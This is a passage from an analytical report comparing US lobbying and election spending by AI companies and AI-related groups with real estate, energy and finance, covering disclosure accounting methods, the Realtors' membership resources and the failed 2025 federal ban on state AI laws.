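| Biggest technology companies | – | $109m | – | $41.8m by June |
| AI-related fees to lobbying firms | – | almost $130m | – | more than $53m by March |

Most of the industry figures come from OpenSecrets. Inside Climate News' *The Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying* (2025) reports OpenSecrets' energy data for 2024 and the first half of 2025. The table doubles the first-half amounts for the whole energy sector, oil and gas, and renewables. The utilities figure is a projection from Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025).

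*2024's Top Lobbying Risers* (Moore, 2025) gives the real estate industry's total for 2024. The Fulcrum reports that the industry spent $34.1 million in the second quarter of 2025, $6 million more than in the first. Doubling the first-half total gives an estimate of about $124 million for the year.

The banking and insurance figure is the $711 million minus securities and real estate, so it includes any error in the real estate estimate. It also depends on how a compiler classifies groups such as America's Health Insurance Plans, which spent $19.6 million and could reasonably count as insurance or as health care.

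The Realtors' 2024 figure is from OpenSecrets and their 2025 figure is from Legis1, which sometimes counts higher. Meta's own reports add up to about $26 million, but Legis1 gives $30 million, probably because it counts some payments to outside firms twice. The Realtors used only six outside firms, compared with Meta's 22, so any error in their total should be smaller. If Legis1's figure for the Realtors is too high, their spending fell by more than 36 percent.

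In the last two rows, the 2026 figures use different definitions from the 2025 ones, so they can't show growth.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

The next table shows how much each industry spent in 2025 for every dollar of AI lobbying under each of the three measures.

| Industry | OpenAI and Anthropic ($6.1m) | Biggest technology companies ($109m) | AI-related fees ($130m) |
|---|---|---|---|
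| Real estate (about $124m) | $20 | $1.14 | $0.95 |
| Oil and gas (about $142m) | $23 | $1.30 | $1.09 |
| Electric utilities (about $150m) | $25 | $1.38 | $1.15 |
| Securities and investment ($195m) | $32 | $1.79 | $1.50 |

Advocates can make AI look weak by saying that Wall Street outspends it by 32 to 1, or powerful by saying that it has already overtaken real estate.

The 32-to-1 ratio compares two companies with an entire industry. A comparison with individual oil companies or utilities would be fairer. Occidental Petroleum spent $12.8 million in 2025 and the utility Southern Company spent $12.2 million, according to Legis1, so each spent about twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together. The National Retail Federation, last of the 50 organisations in Legis1's ranking, spent $10.8 million. Anthropic would spend about $7.9 million a year at its second-quarter rate for 2026, still too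 little to make that list.

The technology companies' budgets are the best of the three measures for comparing industries because, like the oil and gas total, they cover every subject. The biggest technology companies spend $109 million, roughly three-quarters as much as oil and gas. This comparison understates the technology industry's relative spending, because only the oil and gas total includes smaller companies and trade associations.

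A comparison that excludes technology companies' lobbying on tax and trade should also exclude oil companies' lobbying on those subjects. Counting only a quarter of the $109 million as AI lobbying would reduce it to about $27 million, roughly a fifth of the oil and gas total, but that total would still include lobbying on tax and trade.

AI-related fees are the least suitable measure to compare with an industry's spending, because they may include fees from companies in that industry, such as oil companies whose lobbyists mentioned AI. Correcting for in-house spending makes the problem worse. If oil and gas paid outside firms the average 54 percent of its lobbying budget, those firms earned about $76 million from the industry, and AI-related fees were 1.7 times as large.

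Technology looks stronger relative to finance and energy in a list of the largest lobbying clients than in the sector totals, because the industries spread their money differently. Legis1's five biggest spenders in technology (Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft) together reported $92.7 million. The five energy companies and associations in the top 50 reported $59.4 million, although energy and natural resources as a whole spent over four times as much as those five technology companies. No bank appears in the top 50.

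### Comparing AI with other issues

As a policy issue, AI is comparable to subjects such as energy and housing. Bloomberg Government counted 7,274 lobbying filings on energy and nuclear power in 2025, 4,643 on financial institutions and securities, 2,633 on banking and 2,085 on housing. AI has no equivalent count because the lobbying disclosure form doesn't list it as an issue.

Shares of all lobbying are more informative. OpenSecrets counted 15,768 organisations that reported lobbying in 2025, and its own search found that 774 of them, or 4.9 percent, lobbied on AI. That is close to AI's share of lobbying firms' fees, which was at most 4.6 percent.

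Many of the roughly 2,200 people who represented the energy and natural resources sector in the first half of 2025 probably also worked on AI, so it would be a mistake to compare their number with the 3,570 who lobbied on AI.

### What organisations count as lobbying

Line 14 of the LDA report offers organisations with in-house lobbyists three accounting methods.

| Method | Who can use it | What the total covers |
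|---|---|---|
| A, the LDA's definitions | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | Contacts with covered federal officials and the work that supports them |
| B, section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code | Charities that report lobbying under that section | Attempts to influence federal, state and local legislation, including through the public |
| C, section 162(e) of the tax code | Companies and trade associations that can't deduct lobbying costs | Federal and state lobbying, appeals to the public and election spending |

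Congress allowed the tax methods so that organisations wouldn't have to keep two sets of records. *Tax Corner* (2005), a column from the law firm Wiley, explains that companies may use their tax calculations to report lobbying expenses and to work out whether they need to register. Under method C, an organisation can use the same figure for its LDA reports and its taxes, according to State and Federal Communications' *Ask the Experts* (2022).

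Section 162(e) is meant to stop businesses from deducting the cost of political influence. Besides meetings in Washington, it covers contact with state legislators and their staff and attempts to sway the public, according to the law firm Venable (2001). The IRS's *Proxy Tax* applies the section to trade associations, unions and 501(c)(4)s, and describes the costs it covers as "lobbying and political expenditures".

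An organisation that chooses a tax method for its LDA report can't subtract state, local or grassroots spending from the total. *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*, also published by Wiley, notes that the LDA itself doesn't regulate grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to put pressure on officials. An advertising campaign can therefore add millions to an association's reported lobbying if it uses a tax method, and nothing if it doesn't.

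The tax method doesn't always produce a higher figure. Section 162(e) covers contact with a narrower group of executive officials than the LDA does, so an organisation that mostly lobbies federal agencies could report less under method C.

### The Realtors' $86.3 million

The Realtors almost certainly use method C. Real Estate News' *How NAR spent its money in 2024* (2025) found that the association's 2024 tax return listed $86.1 million in expenses that members couldn't deduct because the money went on lobbying or political activity. OpenSecrets' lobbying total for that year was $86.3 million. For 2023, the tax return listed $52.1 million and the lobbying total was about $52 million. Two different definitions would be unlikely to produce such close figures in both years. Line 14 of the association's quarterly reports shows which method it uses.

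The National Association of Realtors' *Federal tax implications of Realtor association political activity*, a memo for its state and local associations, shows how the tax figure works. Each association has to tell members what portion of their dues pays for lobbying and political activity, because members can't deduct that portion.

A spokesperson for the National Association of Realtors said that "a majority of our spending for 2024" went to electing friendly candidates "at every level of government". Taken literally, this means that more than $43 million of the $86.3 million went to elections, including state and local races. That leaves at most $43 million for lobbying in the ordinary sense, which could include lobbying state legislatures and advertising to the public.

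This changes the comparison with AI companies, because Anthropic uses method A, which leaves out all of those costs. With election spending removed, the Realtors outspent OpenAI and Anthropic by at most 17 to 1 in 2024, instead of 35 to 1. The Realtors still spent much more on federal lobbying than either company, but about half of the apparent gap came from how lobbying was defined.

Anthropic's LDA reports show $3.53 million for the first half of 2026. They don't include a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February that paid for work such as public education. Under a wider definition that included attempts to influence the public on legislation, counting the whole gift would raise Anthropic's six-month total to $23.5 million, almost seven times the reported amount. How much of the gift would count depends on how Public First Action used it.

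The Realtors' spending also distorts the total for their industry. Moore reports that real estate had the largest increase in lobbying of any industry in 2024, at 37 percent, which implies a rise of about $40 million. The Realtors account for roughly $34 million of that, so most of the increase came from their election campaign. Without them, real estate lobbying grew by about 11 percent.

For this reason 2025, which had no federal general election, is a better base year than 2024. A researcher who needs election-year figures should read line 14 for each of the largest clients and keep those that use method C separate. If the Realtors repeat their 2024 pattern, their 2026 total will jump again, and AI companies will seem to have fallen further behind even if nobody's lobbying of Congress has changed.

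### Election spending

The order reverses in federal elections. PaidForPolitics' *Who spends election money on the people who write housing policy?* (2026) found that real estate and home building groups had put $10.9 million into federal races by 9 November. They gave $7.1 million directly to campaigns and spent $3.8 million independently to support candidates. AI super PACs, including those on the safety side, spent $79 million on federal candidates, about 21 times real estate's independent spending. Leading the Future alone spent nearly ten times that $3.8 million.

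| 2026 federal elections | Real estate and home building | AI super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent spending on candidates | $3.8m | $79m |
| Direct gifts to campaigns | $7.1m | None |
| Reach | 533 candidates | 68 House and Senate seats |
| Average | about $20,000 a candidate | about $1.2m a seat |

Real estate gives modest sums to hundreds of politicians in both parties, while the AI groups concentrated their election money on far fewer races. The candidate real estate helped most, Senator John Cornyn of Texas, received $566,000 in gifts and independent support, about 5 percent of the industry's total. The AI groups spent more than $20 million on Alex Bores's primary alone. Modest gifts to hundreds of members help a lobbyist get meetings, while a large campaign in one race is better suited to frightening or reassuring other politicians.

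The $10.9 million is probably too low a measure of the industry's election effort. It leaves out $10 million that the same groups gave to other political committees, and it would also miss most of what the Realtors pay for from members' dues, such as help for state and local candidates. If the association again spent more than $43 million on elections, as it seems to have done in 2024, it spent more than Leading the Future's $37.6 million. Its 2026 tax return should show whether it did.

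A political committee's total payments can overstate what it spends directly on elections. HousingWire (2026) reports that the Realtors' committee paid $10.02 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Only $1.27 million went to individual candidates' campaigns and $426,000 to independent expenditures. The rest included transfers to state committees, fundraising costs and $415,795 for a rooftop wall of fame honouring the committee's largest donors.

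The total for finance depends heavily on whether it includes cryptocurrency. Crypto super PACs spent about $170 million on federal candidates, more than twice as much as the AI groups, so including them would put finance far ahead of AI even without counting any banks. Excluding them would require separate totals for the committees of banks, insurers and investment firms.

Every industry's total depends on whether it includes personal gifts. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., in addition to what they gave to Leading the Future. The MAGA Inc. gift would appear in a list of donations by AI executives but not in a list of AI committees. Similarly, an energy total that covers only oil companies' own committees omits what their executives give to party groups. The Campaign Legal Center groups AI companies with industries, including oil and pharmaceuticals,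 that have spent heavily on both elections and lobbying for decades. Testing that comparison with numbers would require treating executives' gifts the same way in each industry.

### Growth

OpenAI and Anthropic have the fastest growth in the table but the smallest increase in dollars. Their combined spending rose by $3.6 million in 2025, while the securities industry's rose by about $40 million.

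OpenAI and Anthropic's spending kept growing quickly in 2026, but some larger rivals' spending did not. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, much the same as in earlier years. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend as much in the second half as in the first, their total for 2026 will be $11.5 million. That total would have to double almost four times to match what electric utilities spent in 2025.

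Almost everyone spent more on lobbyists in 2025, which makes the growth in AI-related fees less impressive. AI-related fees in the fourth quarter were 38 percent higher than a year earlier, while fees for all lobbying rose by 26 percent over the year. Filings on trade rose by 42 percent and filings on tax by 20 percent, as businesses responded to President Trump's tariffs and a large tax bill. A manufacturer that hired more lobbyists to fight tariffs would also raise the AI total if one line of its report mentioned AI.

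Total federal lobbying spending has kept growing in 2026, though more slowly. LegiList shows $4.33 billion for the first three quarters. If the fourth quarter matches their average, the 2026 total will be about $5.8 billion, 8 percent more than in 2025.

An industry can also spend less because it is already getting what it wants. Oil and gas companies slightly reduced their lobbying in early 2025, while the administration and Congress gave them much of what they wanted. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen told Inside Climate News that companies "don't have to spend as much money to get results" when the White House already agrees with them. An anonymous industry source gave a milder explanation, that officials who understood the business needed less persuading.

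The American Clean Power Association, which represents renewable energy companies, spent $4.3 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, more than the American Petroleum Institute. Congress still phased out tax credits that the association's members relied on. Its chief executive, Jason Grumet, said the lobbying had removed a new tax on the industry and slowed the loss of the credits. He has an obvious reason to defend the spending, but he may be right that his members would have done worse without it.

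AI companies that wanted light regulation more closely resembled the oil industry in 2025. The White House already shared many of their aims, so their modest lobbying budgets are weak evidence that they lacked influence. Slocum's explanation fits the sharp rise in Anthropic's spending in 2026, when the company was in open conflict with the administration. One company's experience can't confirm it, especially since Anthropic was also growing quickly and had more money to spend.

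## Comparing members, local branches and staying power

The National Association of Realtors assigns one of its members to every senator and representative in Congress. These 535 estate agents are volunteers, so the association doesn't list them as lobbyists for this work. Spending totals don't include this kind of resource. They also don't show whether $25 million came from one investor, who may never give again, or from the dues of 160,000 members who renew every year.

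### What to measure

| Resource | Useful measure | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Members | People or organisations that paid dues in the past year | Counting email subscribers or petition signatures |
| Local branches | Share of the 435 House districts with a group that has met recently | Counting a contact name on a website as a branch |
| Permanent staff | Employees on the tax return, or FTEs | Treating all staff as policy staff |
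| Steady income | Share of income from the largest donors, and years of spending held in reserve | Using a year with a one-off gift or sale |
| Ties to officials | Meetings a year, and how long senior lobbyists stay | Comparing a group's own count with an official record |

Nonprofits' tax returns cover staff and income, but figures for members, branches and meetings usually come from the organisations themselves, which can stop publishing them. The National Association of Realtors, for example, took decades of membership data off its public website in April 2024, as its membership was falling (Real Estate News, *NAR report touts transparency, but a key omission remains*, 2026).

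### The Realtors

The association had 1,439,163 members on 18 June 2026, according to *Even in a Tougher Market, REALTORS® Are Holding Their Ground* (2026), an article from GAAR, a local Realtors' association. That was 1.7 percent fewer than the 1,463,352 it had a year earlier. The association told Real Estate News that it had just over 1.491 million members at the end of September 2025, which makes the fall since then 3.5 percent, but the June comparison is better because most renewals and departures come early in the year.

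The association is budgeting for a much steeper decline. *NAR directors hold 2027 dues at $156, refer ethics standard* (Han, 2026) reports that its 2027 plans assume 1.2 million members, who would bring in $187 million at $156 each. In 2024, dues came to $303.5 million, or 84 percent of revenue, according to Real Estate News. That was about $200 a member, so the total probably included charges on top of the basic rate.

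The National Association of Realtors has 1,200 state, territorial and local associations beneath it, according to its *America's Largest Trade Association*. They have their own income, which national totals leave out. ProPublica's *Florida Association Of Realtors* lists revenue of $47.1 million in 2024 for the Florida association alone. Most of that probably had nothing to do with politics, but it is still more than the estimated $23 million to $34 million annual cost of the safety network's main advocacy organisations worldwide.

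Adding up the income of all 1,200 associations would count some money twice, because the National Association of Realtors gives them grants. Its *2025 Advocacy Impact* reports that it awarded 62 grants worth $8.3 million in 2025 for campaigns on state and local issues. The national body claims 18 wins and 3 losses for the year, which leaves 41 grants without a reported result.

The National Association of Realtors says each coordinator must contact their assigned member of Congress at least once a quarter, file a report afterwards, answer every call for action and attend an annual meeting. The association counted more than 5,000 meetings with Congress in 2025, and the coordinators seem to have held about 1,200 of them, or a little over two each. Many of the quarterly contacts must therefore have been calls or messages.

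These are the National Association of Realtors' own figures, and they vary. *2025 Advocacy Impact* lists 122 members in the bipartisan real estate caucus in Congress, while the *2025 NAR Annual Report* lists 100. The two documents may simply date from different months.

Members also fund election spending. The Realtors raised $42.3 million for their political committee in 2025 across the national, state and local levels, or about $28 a member. The national committee paid out only $10 million in the 14 months to February 2026, so much of the $42.3 million probably stayed with the state and local associations.

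The best evidence of the association's staying power is that its income held up through a crisis. ProPublica's *National Association Of Realtors* shows that the association's liabilities rose from $263 million to $695 million in 2023, probably because of the Sitzer-Burnett lawsuit over agents' commissions, which it later settled. Its net assets halved, but income from dues and services fell by only 4 percent the next year, and total revenue rose slightly. The tax returns also list only two heads of government affairs between 2015 and 2024, so each had time to get to know several generations of congressional staff.

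### Bankers and oil companies

The American Bankers Association has half the Realtors' revenue but much larger reserves. Its net assets would cover almost five years of spending, according to ProPublica's *American Bankers Association*, compared with about 13 months for the Realtors.

Most of that money arrived in the year to August 2022, when the bankers' association's revenue rose from $140.7 million to $592.8 million because of $456.3 million in "other revenue". Revenue then fell to $150.7 million. A researcher who took 2022 as a typical year would think the association was more than three times its present size.

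The American Petroleum Institute, founded in 1919, has more than 600 member organisations. Association Insight's *American Petroleum Institute*, a directory entry, explains that dues depend on market share, so the biggest oil companies pay the most. The institute also runs certification programmes.

| | Realtors | Bankers | Petroleum Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $360.8m | $175.4m | $252.3m |
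| Staff | 365 (2024) | 389 (2022) | 332 |
| Pay, including executives | $60.4m | $67.9m | – |
| Net assets | $387m | $720m | – |
| Revenue per member | about $240 | – | about $420,000 |

The Realtors' staff figure comes from Paddock Post's *How Membership Dues Are Spent at the National Association of Realtors 2024* (2026), a blog's reading of the tax return. The bankers' figure comes from *American Bankers Association* on Give Freely, a charity directory that used the 2022 filing. The Realtors cut their staff by 14 percent in 2025, which would leave about 314.

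The whole safety network had about 388 full-time equivalents working on policy worldwide in 2025, and each association employs almost that many people. Many of the associations' staff run training, certification or market research and have no part in lobbying. But those services bring in members and money every year, whether or not Congress is considering a bill that affects the industry.

### The nearest AI equivalents

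Technology trade associations have the same legal form as these three but are mostly much smaller. The Data Center Coalition had 15 full-time staff in September 2025, and its latest published revenue, for 2023, was about a hundredth of the Petroleum Institute's. Its size is a poor measure of its strength, because Amazon, Google and its other large members have their own lobbyists and could quickly pay it more. But it lacks local supporters, because a data centre employs few workers once it is running and its neighbours may be its fiercest opponents.

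The US Chamber of Commerce comes closer to the Realtors' local reach, since most sizable towns have a chamber of commerce. But the local chambers are independent of it, and a restaurant owner who belongs to one may have no view on AI.

PauseAI, which began in 2023 and wants to halt training of the most powerful AI systems, is the best-known attempt to build a volunteer movement in the safety network. Its volunteers organise protests and contact lawmakers. Joining is free, so a membership total would be a poor measure of commitment. A better measure would be the number of congressional districts where volunteers met with their representative's office in the past year. The Realtors' coordinators would cover every district if any form of contact counted, not only meetings.

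Safety groups can make up for their lack of members by forming coalitions with unions and churches. These organisations already have dues or donations, local meetings and people in every state. The AFL-CIO's affiliated unions have about 15 million members, ten times as many as the Realtors. But a national leader's signature on an open letter doesn't commit local branches to do anything, and members' interests may conflict with the safety groups' goals. Electricians and construction workers, for example, get jobs from building data centres. Before counting a coalition partner's members as a resource for AI policy, a researcher should look for local action, such as branches that called their senators about a bill.

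### Which AI organisations depend on one or two donors?

| Organisation | Main donors | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (the super PAC itself) | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | More than 99% |
| Meta's election committees | Meta | Apparently all |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | Most |
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | About 80% |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | 40% or less |

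Many smaller safety groups depend on the same people indirectly, because Coefficient supplied about three-quarters of the field's traceable grants in 2025. Public First Action may also depend on one or two other donors, whose names it doesn't have to publish. The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, but he gave it in 2021 and can't take it back.

Leading the Future lost a third of what it had raised when Greg Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million. More than a tenth of the Realtors' members would have to leave for the group to lose the same amount.

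But a few rich donors can act much faster than a mass membership. Leading the Future raised $50 million within five months of registering. The Realtors, who surveyed people from 86 committees, boards and forums to review their own governance, would struggle to move that fast. They also depend on a rule that, in many places, ties access to property listings to membership. Several lawsuits have challenged the rule, and if the courts struck it down everywhere, the association could lose a large part of its income.

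### Brulle's $900 million

Total income is a reasonable measure of what an organisation could draw on, but a bad measure of what it spends on one issue. In 2014 Robert Brulle, then a sociologist at Drexel University, published an analysis of 91 organisations that opposed climate policy. They included trade associations and think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation, and their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year. Many people took this as the amount spent on fighting climate policy, but Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* pointed out that much of it went on other things.

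*Climate Dollars*, a critique by the conservative Capital Research Center, objects that the total includes the entire budgets of think tanks that work on many issues and of a rural electricity cooperative that did very little advocacy. It estimates that at most 5 to 6 percent of the groups' spending went to climate work, or about $45 million to $54 million of the $900 million. The centre based this partly on counts of web pages and media mentions, which is a crude method, and it had a political reason to prefer a low number. But even if the true share were three times as high, more than four-fifths of the money would have gone to other work.

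The same method would give very large totals for AI. The Realtors' lobbying reports mention AI, so all $360.8 million of their revenue would count, although AI is only a small part of what they lobby on. If the bankers and the Petroleum Institute also qualified, the three associations would add up to $788 million, without counting any AI companies.

Counting whole budgets would distort some totals more than others. Americans for Responsible Innovation works on little besides AI and other new technology, so counting its whole budget would be nearly right. But the industry total would include the full budget of every bank, hospital and estate agents' group that mentioned AI, and the public-interest total would include those of the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO. The specialist safety groups would look tiny beside both. Including their funders as well would inflate the safety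 total by counting Coefficient's grants twice.

### Do resources predict who wins?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would be worth $200 million to each of five companies and cost the public $1 billion, or about $3 for each of 340 million Americans. The companies would have good reason to pay for lobbyists, but each American would have little reason to fight the rule over $3, especially since they would benefit anyway if others stopped it.

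Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem by offering something that only members get. Estate agents who join the Realtors mainly for access to listings also pay for its lobbying, whether or not they support it. Unions offer contracts and workplace representation. PauseAI has no comparable benefit, so Olson's theory suggests that the group will struggle to build a mass membership and that borrowing members from unions and churches makes sense.

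*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the best-known test of whether resources decide outcomes, is less favourable to big spenders. It covers 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. The issues were chosen at random, which avoids a bias in studies of famous fights, which tend to pick cases in which money seemed to win. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*, the team went through 20,000 lobbying reports, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

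Baumgartner and colleagues found that 60 percent of the campaigns they studied failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. They also found a very strong bias towards existing policy, although when change came it was often large.

Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, attribute much of the weak link between money and lobbying success to the fact that rich and poor groups were usually on the same side. A small charity can win because a large company wants the same thing, and spending by the company's rivals can offset its own. AI policy has similar alliances, such as record companies and artists' groups that both want stronger copyright protection.

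The finding doesn't mean that money is useless. The Cato Institute's review of the book notes that business had more resources and that money helps groups take part in policy debates, while the concerns of the poor seldom reached the agenda. A study of live issues can't measure money's effect on issues that nobody raises, or the advantages that earlier lobbying has written into law. The data also predate super PACs.

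The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the book with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups affect what becomes law. It argues that total spending on each side tends to cancel out, but a few entrenched groups still have more influence than the rest. If so, a new AI company can't become as influential as the Realtors just by matching their budget for a year.

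### Testing the theories on preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out in December without a separate vote. NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition.

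The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but not all of the 99 had opposed it from the start. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the ban clearly lacked the support to survive, even though industry outspent the safety groups several times over.

This fits the finding that resources don't decide outcomes and that existing policy is hard to shift. But it is a weak test, because if 60 percent of campaigns fail, failure was the more likely outcome even without knowing the budgets.

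The Realtors list five of their priorities that became law in the same bill. Four mostly kept or extended existing tax rules, including the mortgage interest deduction. The fifth temporarily quadrupled the cap on deductions for state and local taxes. The association needed Congress to act because some of the existing rules were about to expire, but it was asking a Republican majority to continue tax cuts that the party already supported.

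The Realtors have been less successful when they want something new. Congress created the tax exemption for profits on home sales almost 30 years ago and has never adjusted it for inflation. By the end of 2025, the association's campaign to change this had won new sponsors for a bill and the president's support, but no law had passed. The Realtors have 1.4 million members and a coordinator for every member of Congress and still can't reliably change the status quo, so it isn't surprising that AI companies couldn't do it in a few months.

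Olson's argument can explain why a handful of companies with a great deal at stake lost to a scattered public. The public didn't have to organise, because state officials had as concentrated an interest as any company. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators stood to lose their own power to make and enforce laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the ban. State officials have offices in every state, permanent staff, tax revenue and long-standing ties to their states' members of Congress. Their letters cost almost nothing, so they would barely show up in a spending total.

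Local presence would therefore have been a better guide to the outcome on preemption than lobbying budgets. One case can't establish a rule, particularly when the result is already known. A proper test would copy the 2009 study's design by choosing AI bills at random, recording each side's money, members and local reach in advance, and following the bills for several years.

The bias towards existing policy also works against the safety network. It helped protect state AI laws in 2025, but it would make it easier for AI companies to block a federal law that set safety standards for them. The companies can also make gains without Congress, as they did in December 2025, when an order from President Trump gave them part of what the Senate had refused.
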